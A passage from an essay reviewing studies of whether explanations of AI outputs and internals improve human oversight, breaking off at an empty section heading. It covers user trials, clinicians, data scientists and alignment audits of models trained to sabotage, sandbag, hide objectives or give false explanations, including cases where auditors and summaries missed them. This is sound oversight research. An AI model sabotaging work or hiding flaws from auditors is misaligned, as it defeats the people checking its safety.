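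These figures come mostly from correlations between people's answers. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations, but not the feelings of transparency, trust or responsibility. The explanations correlated only weakly with mistakes (0.105), trust (0.097) and responsibility (0.100). With 200 people, a correlation needs to reach about 0.14 to be statistically significant. Because the questionnaire came after the car judgements, some participants may have followed the AI first and held it responsible later. An experiment could test the responsibility account more directly by telling a random half of the participants that they would have to defend their decisions.

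## Do explanations raise trust when the AI is wrong?

Trusting an AI more helps people when it is right but harms them when it is wrong. Most of the experiments described so far measured how people felt about a system or about their own understanding of it, not whether explanations improved their decisions. To test this, researchers compare how often people accept right and wrong outputs, with and without explanations.

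### The two acceptance rates

Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, to a user who can't tell the right answers from the wrong ones and accepts 70% of each. The user accepts 56 right answers and rejects 6 wrong ones, making 62 good decisions. If explanations persuade the user to accept 90% of each, good decisions rise to 74. The user now trusts the AI more but is no better at spotting errors, and accepts 18 of the 20 wrong answers instead of 14.

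A rise in trust therefore proves nothing by itself, and neither does a rise in accuracy if the AI is usually right. The ability to judge appears in the gap between two rates:

gap = share of right outputs accepted − share of wrong outputs accepted

In the example, the gap is zero before and after. The gap can also widen while overall trust stays the same. Suppose half of an AI's answers are right, and a user goes from accepting 70% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones to accepting 80% and 40%. The user still accepts 60% of all answers, but rejects fewer right ones and accepts fewer wrong ones. The gap can even widen while people accept more wrong outputs, if their acceptance of right outputs rises by more. An overseer who mainly fears approving something dangerous therefore needs to see both rates.

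Early experiments often failed to distinguish between explanations that helped people judge an AI's answers and explanations that only made people more likely to accept them. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) explains that an AI often outperforms the people it advises, so explanations can look useful merely because they encourage people to accept its answers. Later researchers chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good. In one such study, Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations, even those written by humans, made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right, and did not improve their decisions overall.

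### More acceptance of right and wrong answers alike

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, made the same comparison with text from ChatGPT. In their main experiment, 308 people answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional chatbot called Theta also answered each question, and half of its answers were wrong. Its answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The explanations gave facts supporting the answer but did not describe how a model had reached it.

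| Theta's answer came with | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) | Confidence when Theta was wrong (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 | 4.92 |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 | 5.47 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 | 5.43 |
| An explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 | 5.61 |

The first gap is negative because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers tended to sound more plausible than its right ones.

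Adding an explanation raised acceptance of Theta's right answers by 11.0 points and of its wrong answers by 4.6. This slightly widened the gap between the two, although Kim and colleagues don't list the difference between the increases among their significant results. More worryingly, on the questions Theta got wrong, an explanation reduced the share of people who answered correctly from 21.8% to 17.2%, while people's average confidence in their own answers rose by about half a point. They also rated the justifications for wrong answers about as highly as those for right ones (5.51 and 5.52 out of 7).

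Explanations also made people less curious. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, 65.3% of participants wrote a follow-up question they would have liked to ask, compared with 27.6% when it added an explanation. This bears on the argument's fourth premise, that overseers act on the confidence they feel.

Asking for more explanation may not help either. Before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer three questions each. The participants then tried again with follow-up prompts, such as requests for a step-by-step explanation. They changed their answers in only 3 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 and fell in 8. The sample was small, and some people became more confident for good reasons, such as checking a source.

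People can sometimes adjust an output instead of accepting or rejecting it outright, as when a recruiter raises a score that seems too low. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) asked 218 people to rate six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Participants saw each applicant's CV and an algorithm's estimate of how well the applicant suited the job. For three applicants, the estimate matched the average judgement of a group of graduate students in organisational psychology. For the other three, it was 40% too low.

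Half the participants also saw a bar chart showing how five details, including final grade and English skills, had raised or lowered the estimate. When the estimate was too low, the researchers also lowered the bars. For instance, a fluent English speaker might have a negative bar for English. The researchers hoped people would compare the chart with the CV and notice the error.

When the estimate was too low, people who saw a chart stayed closer to it than people who didn't (*p* = .003). The charts made little difference when the estimate was accurate. The effect was modest. Seeing a chart correlated at −0.17 with distance from the estimate when the estimate was inaccurate, which amounts to about 3% of the variation in distance, and at −0.05 when it was accurate. The researchers found the effect in an exploratory analysis, which they ran after finding no support for their hypothesis that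 explanations would help people notice errors.

Participants partly corrected the inaccurate estimates. On a scale from 0 to 100, their ratings differed from the inaccurate estimates by 26.9 points on average and from the accurate ones by 14.7. The charts seem to have weakened this correction without making participants feel more trusting, because trust ratings were almost uncorrelated with seeing a chart. A trust questionnaire alone would therefore have missed the effect. Participants did feel they understood the algorithm better with charts, rating their understanding at 3.04 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.58 without them.

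### Arguments for an answer, and arguments on both sides

Overseers increasingly have to judge answers that they could not have produced themselves. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recreated this situation by asking high school graduates to judge answers to hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation, but most could not solve the problems. Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, an openly available reasoning model. Four of the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

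The researchers divided participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers. A second also saw the reasoning trace, the text R1 wrote while working towards its answer, and a third saw a summary of the trace. The fourth group read a one-sided explanation, which another model wrote afterwards to argue that the answer was right. The fifth read a two-sided explanation, with arguments for and against the answer.

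| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues conclude in their abstract that reasoning traces and explanations written afterwards make people accept more answers, right or wrong, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The table supports these claims only in part. Acceptance of wrong answers rose only with the one-sided explanation, and only by 3.8 points. It hardly changed with the reasoning trace and fell slightly with the summary. The trace also widened the gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers as much as the two-sided explanation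 did.

Compared with the answer alone, the two-sided explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 7.3 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by the same amount. The reasoning trace improved results almost entirely by making people accept more right answers. If these differences are real, an overseer whose priority is to avoid approving wrong answers would still have reason to prefer the two-sided explanation.

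The differences between groups may be due to chance. Each percentage rests on about 100 judgements, so two groups could easily differ by 14 points without any real effect. The true margin is probably wider, because each person made eight judgements that were not independent. The 3.8-point rise and the 7.3-point fall in acceptance of wrong answers are both well within that margin. Only the increases in acceptance of right answers with the one-sided explanation and the reasoning trace are large enough to stand out, and only barely.

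Palod and colleagues also report a measure they call false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was 47.3% when people saw the answer alone, 43.9% with the one-sided explanation, and 40.9% with the two-sided explanation. People accepted more wrong answers with the one-sided explanation than with the answer alone, but false trust fell because they also accepted many more right ones. The measure is therefore useful for judging how far to rely on an approved answer, but less useful for judging how many wrong answers will get through.

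Explanations may have helped some people who knew little about a problem. Participants who said they did not know how to solve it judged 46.7% of answers correctly without an explanation and 51.2% to 58.9% with one, depending on the type of explanation. These subgroups are even smaller, but their results count against the idea that explanations persuade people who cannot check an answer but do not help them judge it.

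The participants were poor judges of which explanations had helped them. After each problem, they said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes most often for the one-sided explanations, in 83.0% of cases, even though a different model had written them independently. The reasoning traces, which R1 had produced while working out its answer, had the lowest rate, at 56.5%.

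When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they did not, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. This does not prove that finding a trace helpful caused the mistakes, since people may call a trace helpful because it supports an answer they already believe. But an overseer who chose explanations by asking these participants would have picked the one-sided ones, which led people to accept the most wrong answers.

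### Averages over many studies

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles on classification tasks. ("XAI" stands for explainable AI.) Across 7,706 participants, people who received an AI's prediction with an explanation were 0.09 standard deviations more accurate than people who received only the prediction (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If scores on a task had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the improvement would be less than 1.5 points. People who received both predictions and explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people who had no AI help, so most of the benefit seems to come from the predictions.

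Even this small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, based on factors such as whether the researchers assigned people to groups properly and whether they excluded participants afterwards. The average gain from explanations was 0.05 standard deviations in studies at low risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those at high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall gain fell to 0.07, with a confidence interval that included zero. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Explanations that scored the importance of inputs had an average effect of 0.11, examples of similar cases 0.07, and descriptions of what would have changed the prediction −0.02.

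These figures measure accuracy, which can rise because people accept more of a good AI's answers, as in the invented example above. People's ability to spot errors could therefore have improved by less than 0.09. It could also have improved by more in studies where the AI was often wrong, or where explanations made people more selective without making them accept more answers.

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025), the nearest equivalent for trust, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218). This correlation is weak, accounting for about 4% of the variation in trust. But if it came from experiments comparing two groups of equal size, one with explanations and one without, it would correspond to a difference in trust of about 0.4 standard deviations, more than four times Haag's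 figure for accuracy.

The two reviews cover different studies, so this ratio does not measure the first premise. When researchers ask users to rate both how explainable and how trustworthy a system is, users who like the system may rate it highly on both. Atf and Lewis also did not separate trust in right outputs from trust in wrong ones, so some of the extra trust may have been deserved. Haag's result is firmer evidence for the premise, because it suggests that the explanations researchers have usually tested do little to improve decisions.

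### Explanations that make errors easy to see

Some explanations can help a great deal even when the average effect is close to zero. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit of being right. People have little reason to check an explanation if checking takes as long as doing the original task, but they may use one that lets them spot an error quickly.

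Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea in five studies with 731 people in total. Participants had to find which of four exits was the true exit of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time in most of the studies. The explanation was a highlighted route from the start to the AI's suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

In the hardest mazes (50 squares wide), people who saw the highlighted route accepted fewer wrong exits than people who saw only the AI's suggestion. The estimated reduction, on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, was 1.74 (95% interval 0.89 to 2.76). It was 0.92 in medium mazes (−0.31 to 2.08) and 0.16 in easy ones (−1.68 to 2.17). The route may have helped somewhat in medium mazes, but the estimate is too uncertain to tell. People could solve the easy mazes without help, so the route saved them little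 effort.

The form of the explanation also mattered. Some participants received the same route as written directions ("left, up, right") and had to trace it through the maze themselves. They accepted about as many wrong exits as people with no explanation. In another study, people made fewer such mistakes when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent, which also suggests they were deciding how much effort to make.

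Two small exploratory tests made the errors even more obvious. In one, the route turned blue once it had crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong exit. In the other, the route stopped at the wall, so the explanation was incomplete, but anyone could see where it ended. The 16 participants in that test also accepted fewer wrong exits than people who had no explanation.

Mazes are an unusually favourable case because a false route has to cross a wall, which anyone can see. A language model can write a convincing argument for a false answer with no such visible fault. Still, results from other tasks fit the same pattern. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil, for example, gave the country about 213 million of South America's 430 million people, which is roughly half, not two thirds.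 People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, though, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

Links to sources also reduced acceptance of Theta's wrong answers, from 78.2% to 68.2%, although 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. People who clicked were more often right, but they may have been more careful to begin with. The bar charts in the study of job applicants contained evidence of the errors, but people had to compare each bar with the CV to find it. They may have behaved like the people with written directions, who had all the information they needed but did not use it.

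Errors of omission are harder to see. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people an AI's moral judgement about a picture and a short scenario, and the reasoning behind it. The researchers had added contradictions or made-up details to some of the reasoning, or removed steps from it. Each participant saw one example and said whether it contained an error.

| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Trust in the system (1–7) |
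|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |

About one in six people reported an error when the reasoning was sound, and a missing step raised that rate by only about 24 percentage points. People who failed to notice a planted error trusted the system almost as much as those who had read sound reasoning, with average ratings of 3.12 and 3.23. Those who noticed one gave an average rating of 1.99. Confident wording, such as "without doubt", also made people less likely to report errors. They did so in 40.5% of cases, compared with 47.0% when the wording was neutral, while average trust was the same.

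Every participant saw some reasoning, so the study cannot show whether they would have done better with none. But the finding about missing steps is directly relevant to partial explanations. Park and colleagues also gave six AI models the same task, and missing steps were again the hardest errors to detect. The models caught between 30% and 68% of them. A prompt that asked specifically about omissions raised detection to 90% in one test, but it also caused false alarms on half of the sound texts.

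An explanation can also disclose shortcomings. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, asked 21 crowd workers to choose the more trustworthy of two AI-written responses, one better than the other. They then showed the workers the same pairs with truthful notes, for example that a response had no traceable source or covered only one aspect of the topic. The workers chose the better response in 84 of 300 comparisons without the notes and 165 with them. The study had no separate control group, so seeing each pair twice may explain some of the change. The notes were also closer to warnings than to accounts of how a model works.

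### Which form of the first premise survives

The evidence does not show that explanations generally make people accept more wrong outputs. Kim and colleagues found higher acceptance, and Hunsicker and colleagues found that people stayed closer to bad estimates, but acceptance of wrong answers hardly changed with reasoning traces and fell with explanations in the hardest mazes. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that when an explanation gives reasons for an output and people cannot easily check it, their confidence tends to rise more than their ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones.

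Many explanations of a network's internals probably belong in this category. An overseer can check a route through a maze at a glance, but checking a circuit takes further experiments on the network. Even a correct circuit may not show whether the model's answer is right. However, participants in these studies never judged a whole model, and most were not professionals in the task they were given.

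The narrower claim also leaves open whether explanations do more harm than good, which depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Suppose the increases that Kim and colleagues found applied to 1,000 outputs, 900 of them right. Explanations would lead people to accept 99 more right outputs and about five more wrong ones. They would do more good than harm unless accepting a wrong output was more than about 20 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. It isn't for a trivia question, but it easily might be when people are deciding whether to approve an AI system that could do serious harm.

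## Whether experts and auditors are misled too

Regulators and company safety staff have more training and more time than the volunteers in the experiments on trust and acceptance, so the volunteers' behavior may be a poor guide to theirs. Professionals are warier in some ways, but they also make some of the same mistakes. Hardly anyone has tested how explanations affect the decision to approve a whole model.

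### Data scientists and their own tools

Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), studied people who build models professionally. They first interviewed six data scientists about problems that commonly spoil a model, such as badly filled-in missing values. They then planted such problems in 1994 US census data and trained models to predict who earned more than $50,000. For example, they changed the ages of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, so the models wrongly treated being 38 as a strong sign of a high income.

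Eleven data scientists explored one of these models with one of two widely used tools, which chart how much each input raises or lowers the prediction. The charts showed the spike at 38, but only four of the eleven questioned it. Another participant remarked, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants noticed 2.5 of six problems, yet they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. In *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (MIT Technology Review, 2020), Kaur said it was surprising to see people invent stories to explain oddities in the data. Two participants, by contrast, made little use of the tools because the charts explained less than they had expected.

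The team then surveyed 197 practitioners, using the same data, models and tools. About half saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the names of the inputs, so that the least important ones appeared to matter most. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it about as ready for deployment as the others did, and few people in either group mentioned any suspicion. About two thirds of all participants gave ratings above neutral, although every model was trained on the flawed data. For each type of chart, at most 5.6% could accurately describe what its scores meant.

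People with longer experience of machine learning read the charts more accurately, had less confidence in the models and gave lower deployment ratings. People who read the charts more accurately also tended to be more confident in their own understanding (a correlation of 0.49), which is evidence against the idea that such confidence is unfounded. However, accuracy was tested with questions such as which input was the third most important, and reading that off a chart is much easier than finding a flaw in a model.

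Because every participant had charts, the study could not show that the tools made people more eager to deploy the models, although MIT Technology Review reported that they did. Most participants who gave high ratings cited intuition and past experience as their reasons, and they might have approved the models just as readily without an explanation. The models were also simpler than neural networks.

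### Doctors with biased advice

A 2023 trial by Jabbour and colleagues in the medical journal *JAMA* had a comparison group without explanations. In the trial, 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Six cases came with an AI's predictions, and the researchers had deliberately biased the AI in three of them. About half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the predictions. The clinicians' accuracy without AI was 73.0%. The table shows the changes from that baseline in percentage points.

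| AI model | Predictions alone | Predictions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations of the biased models clearly showed that they relied on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Clinicians know that bone density does not cause pneumonia. Even so, explanations recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost, a gain that may be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2).

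The same interval makes it unlikely that explanations lowered the clinicians' accuracy by more than 2.7 points. So the trial is evidence that explanations failed to protect experts from a bad model, not that they misled experts further. The failure matters for oversight because regulatory guidance had recommended explanations to limit the harm from models' errors. An official who approved a biased model assuming that doctors would see its explanations would have been relying on a safeguard that barely worked.

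*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans, in which explanations also added little. An AI's predictions raised the surgeons' accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding highlighted images raised it to 88.5%, but that gain was not significant.

An explanation might help experts more when they can act on it. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, gave 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology a neural network that scores an image for clinical concepts, such as "plaque" or "scale", and works out a diagnosis from those scores. The doctors could see the scores, change any they thought wrong and watch the diagnosis update. The explanation was unusually faithful, since the diagnosis did depend on the concepts, but it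 was still partial because it did not show how the network had found them in the image.

The model's first answer was right for 70% of the images, so a perfect judge would have agreed with it 70% of the time. The doctors' diagnoses matched it 77.5% of the time, or 80.8% if we include answers the model gave after the doctors had changed the scores. The doctors were right 78.3% of the time, which implies that they accepted roughly nine in ten of the model's right answers and about half of its wrong ones. All of them had explanations, so we can't tell whether they would have accepted fewer wrong answers without any.

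Seven of the 12 doctors changed at least one score. On the images where they changed a score, they agreed with the model's first answer 65.6% of the time, compared with 81.8% on the rest. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that making corrections helps people trust a model about as much as it deserves. But the doctors may have changed the scores because they already doubted the answer. The seven were also about as accurate as the other five (78.6% and 78.0%).

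### Whether looking inside helps auditors

An auditor looks for faults in a model rather than taking its advice. To test auditors, researchers train a hidden flaw into a model and ask people who don't know what it is to find it. Marks and colleagues did this in 2025 with a model whose hidden objective was to exploit its reward system. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the objective. Anthropic later gave the challenge to an AI agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools, which succeeded 42% of the time (*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, 2025). Four teams are too few to show how much any tool contributed. The exercise also included no models without a hidden flaw, so it could not show whether a team would have wrongly reported one.

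*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that auditors at the UK AI Security Institute misjudged four of five models. They said they were "confident" that one model was the only one fit to deploy, but that model was flawed. They had relied mainly on the models' answers and put little weight on probes of internal activity, although the probes would have led them to somewhat better predictions. So auditors can have false confidence even without an explanation of a model's internals, and they can also be wrong to distrust one.

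Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI auditor in place of people, which made larger comparisons possible. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The auditor investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat alone. The best tool, which had another AI write many varied openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model.

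Tools that use a model's internals gave mixed results. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models to audit, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on the models trained most effectively not to confess. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, though they helped a great deal with one model that was biased against AI regulation. The auditor found that bias in 8 of 16 runs with them and in 1 of 16 with chat alone, but two tools that did not use internals led it to the bias in 15 of 16.

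One internal tool hurt the auditor's results throughout. It shifted a model's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty, but the altered models often reported faults they did not have. The auditor followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

Even so, the benchmark doesn't measure false confidence. The auditor made ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any of them was right, so nine wrong guesses didn't lower its score. False alarms can be common. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), an AI auditor found planted flaws in 96% of its runs on 32 medical models, but many of the other problems it reported were not confirmed when checked.

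In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested whether an explanation helps an auditor predict a model's decisions. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by rules the researchers knew. Some models also learned to explain their decisions truthfully, and some learned to cite details that played no part in those decisions. An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. The table shows the percentage it predicted correctly, with a margin of error of about two points on each figure.

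| Given besides the ten decisions | Models trained without explanations | Models trained to explain truthfully | Models trained to explain falsely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Input highlighting (best method) | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

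True explanations raised the auditor's accuracy by 8.8 points, and false ones lowered it by 1.9 points, a drop that could be due to chance. If these figures held generally, explanations would improve the average accuracy of an auditor who could not tell true ones from false ones, as long as more than about 18% were true. This counts against the argument that a doubtful explanation is worse than none. But this auditor could compare each explanation with ten real decisions, and the researchers did not measure its confidence.

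Input highlighting gave a steady gain, but sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing did not reliably help. Zhong and colleagues expect real audits to be harder, because the rules were simple and the models had only about two billion weights.

The way researchers plant a flaw in a model also affects how easily auditors find it. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that auditors without access to internals were much better at finding a bias in models that readily put it into words (a correlation of 0.79). *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that gains on planted behaviours may not carry over to natural ones.

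### From judging outputs to approving a model

An effect that explanations have on doctors checking an AI's diagnoses could be larger, smaller or absent in regulators deciding whether to approve a model. A doctor can compare a diagnosis with the X-ray, but a regulator has to predict how the model will behave with inputs that nobody has tried. Doctors also make many such judgements and may learn from their mistakes, whereas a regulator might approve a few models a year and never find out which decisions were wrong. But regulators can ask for more tests or restrict the model's use, options that most experiments on single outputs leave out.

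The closest test of model approval so far is in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two benign ones. One researcher, who plays a similar role in the company's real audits, had two hours to judge all five using reports from an automated auditing agent. The researcher classified every model correctly, which had a 1 in 32 chance of happening by random guessing. The researcher put the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and would have tried to block their broad deployment.

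The agent's overall summaries flagged only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two in individual conversations, but left this out when it condensed thousands of conversations into a report. The researcher found the evidence by reading the most suspicious conversations. An overseer who had seen only the summaries might well have cleared two saboteurs. The summaries described behaviour rather than internals, but a partial account of either can leave out the evidence that matters. The test was also fairly easy, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide their actions, and its result depends on one person.

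None of these studies measured whether an explanation makes people more likely to approve a bad model. Kaur and colleagues asked people about a whole model but gave all of them explanations. Jabbour and colleagues included a group without explanations, but the clinicians judged individual patients. Sheshadri and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues made the right comparison, but the auditor was an AI. The Neural Transparency study compared people with and without a view of a chatbot's internals, but the participants were lay users who had designed the chatbot themselves.

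### An experiment on approval

A direct test would need a set of models, half sound and half with serious planted flaws. The researchers would plant the flaws in several ways and put some of them outside the part of the network that the explanation covers. The participants would be people who oversee models as part of their job, such as safety staff, auditors and regulators.

All participants would receive the same behavioural test results. A random third would receive nothing else and would be told that nobody had examined the model's internals. Another third would also receive a true but partial explanation. The rest would receive an equally long technical text with no bearing on the model's safety, to test whether technical detail alone is persuasive. Each participant would estimate the chance of a serious flaw and then approve the model, reject it or ask for more tests.

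The researchers would compare how often each group approved sound and flawed models, and whether participants' estimates matched the true rate of flaws. If people given the partial explanation approved more flawed models and asked for fewer tests than people given no explanation, that would be the harm the argument predicts. If they approved more sound models but no more flawed ones, the explanation would have improved their judgement.

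The amount of work required is one likely reason why nobody has reported such an experiment. Suppose people without an explanation approve 20% of flawed models, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 30%. They would need about 290 judgements of flawed models and 290 of sound ones in each of three groups, or about 1,740 in total. At the pace of Anthropic's auditor, who spent 24 minutes on each model, this would take about 700 hours. The UK team had 160 person-hours for its first attempt at five models, and at that pace the experiment would take about 56,000 hours. The researchers would need even more judgements if each person made several, because judgements by the same person are not independent.

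## Explanations found in networks that have learned nothing

An explanation can mislead even a careful expert if the method that produced it would give an equally convincing one for any network. Researchers can check for this by running the method on a network that has learned nothing. The result is a null baseline, which shows what the method produces when the thing they are looking for is absent.

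### The dead salmon

For *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. The standard analysis divides a scan into small blocks, called voxels, and tests each one for a change in signal during the task. Of the 8,064 voxels tested, 16 showed a significant change, including a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

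A change counted as significant if chance would produce it less than once in 1,000 tests. With 8,064 tests, chance alone should produce about eight such results. Neighbouring voxels also give similar readings, so false positives tend to form clusters that look like real activity. Correcting for the number of tests left no active voxels, even at much looser thresholds.

The major software packages for analysing brain scans already included such corrections, but many researchers did not use them. For the later journal version of the paper, Bennett and colleagues checked 490 studies in five journals and found that 347 had used them. Some of the findings in the other 143 were probably real, but a reader could not tell which ones from the significant voxels alone.

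### Probes on a random language model

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the same idea to BERT, an early language model, with random weights instead of its learned ones. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and compared its internal activity with whether each review was positive or negative. Some of this activity correlated with the positive or negative labels at the usual 5% significance threshold, and a probe predicted the labels better than guessing.

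Correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations, as it did for the salmon. The probe's success is harder to dismiss, because a random network still gives each word its own pattern of numbers. A probe can learn that the pattern for "terrible" tends to go with bad reviews, using information that was already in the words and that the network only passed on.

The paper therefore proposes a stricter comparison than guessing. Researchers train the same kind of probe on the real network and on *B* copies with fresh random weights. They count the copies on which the probe does at least as well as on the real network, call this number *k*, and calculate:

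*p* = (1 + *k*) ÷ (*B* + 1)

With 100 copies, the lowest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

This test gave different results for three findings. Probes for sentiment did much better than guessing in every layer of the trained BERT, but they were not significantly better than probes on the random copies in any layer. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, beat the random copies only in the middle layers. The third finding, that language models represent where places are on a map, passed the test. In a small Pythia model, the numbers that represent place names before the first layer accounted for about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did better, and by the end of the network their lead was about 25 times the typical spread among the random copies.

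BERT may still represent sentiment, and its lead over the random copies tended to grow in later layers. But the probe's accuracy does not establish that BERT represents sentiment. Suppose an overseer hears that a probe detects deception in a model's activity with 80% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. If the same probe scored 75% on a random network, training would account for only five of the 30 points above chance.

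### Pictures that survive the loss of the network

Input highlighting had shown the same problem years earlier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) took a network that classifies images and replaced its weights with random ones, starting from the output end, until nothing it had learned remained. At each stage they made new maps of the pixels that supposedly mattered. The simplest method measures how much a small change in each pixel would change the output, and its maps changed substantially. Guided Backprop, a popular refinement, discards negative influences and gives cleaner pictures. Its maps hardly changed, so a viewer would have seen a clear picture of a bird whether or not the network could recognise one.

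The team also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture without using a trained model.

Several researchers have disputed parts of this work. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), an earlier workshop paper by the same team, had claimed more broadly that random and trained networks produce similar explanations. In a reply, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) traced the result for Integrated Gradients, a method they had helped to invent, to the way the team had compared the maps. About 80% of the pixels in the test images were black, and the method always gives black pixels a score of zero, so any two maps agreed on most pixels.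 The comparison also ignored whether a pixel counted for or against the answer. When Sundararajan and Taly kept that distinction, the correlation between the maps fell from nearly 1 to zero. In their later paper, Adebayo and colleagues treat Integrated Gradients as a mixed case, in which the maps look alike but the signs of the scores change.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) defended Guided Backprop. Most of the original test images show a single centred object, so a map that highlights the object could be correct for both a trained network and a random one. Yona and Greenfeld made images with two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the espresso's group. Guided Backprop then highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the random one.

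The test can also give high scores to bad explanations. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) compared it with a check that blurs patches of an image to see whether the network's prediction depends on the highlighted parts. Guided Backprop did much better on this check than the simple method, which had passed the randomisation test. To explain the disagreement, they proved that pure noise scores very well on the randomisation test, because two noisy maps never resemble each other. They added that when only the upper layers are random, the lower layers still filter out the same parts of the image as before, such as the surface of a lake, so a faithful map should still leave those parts dark.

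The point about lower layers does not explain why the Guided Backprop maps still looked the same in the last stage of Adebayo and colleagues' experiment, when every layer was random. Yona and Greenfeld's point might explain it. A Guided Backprop map of a lone bird is therefore poor evidence of what a network has learned, but the method may still be informative when an image contains several things the network could have used.

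### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

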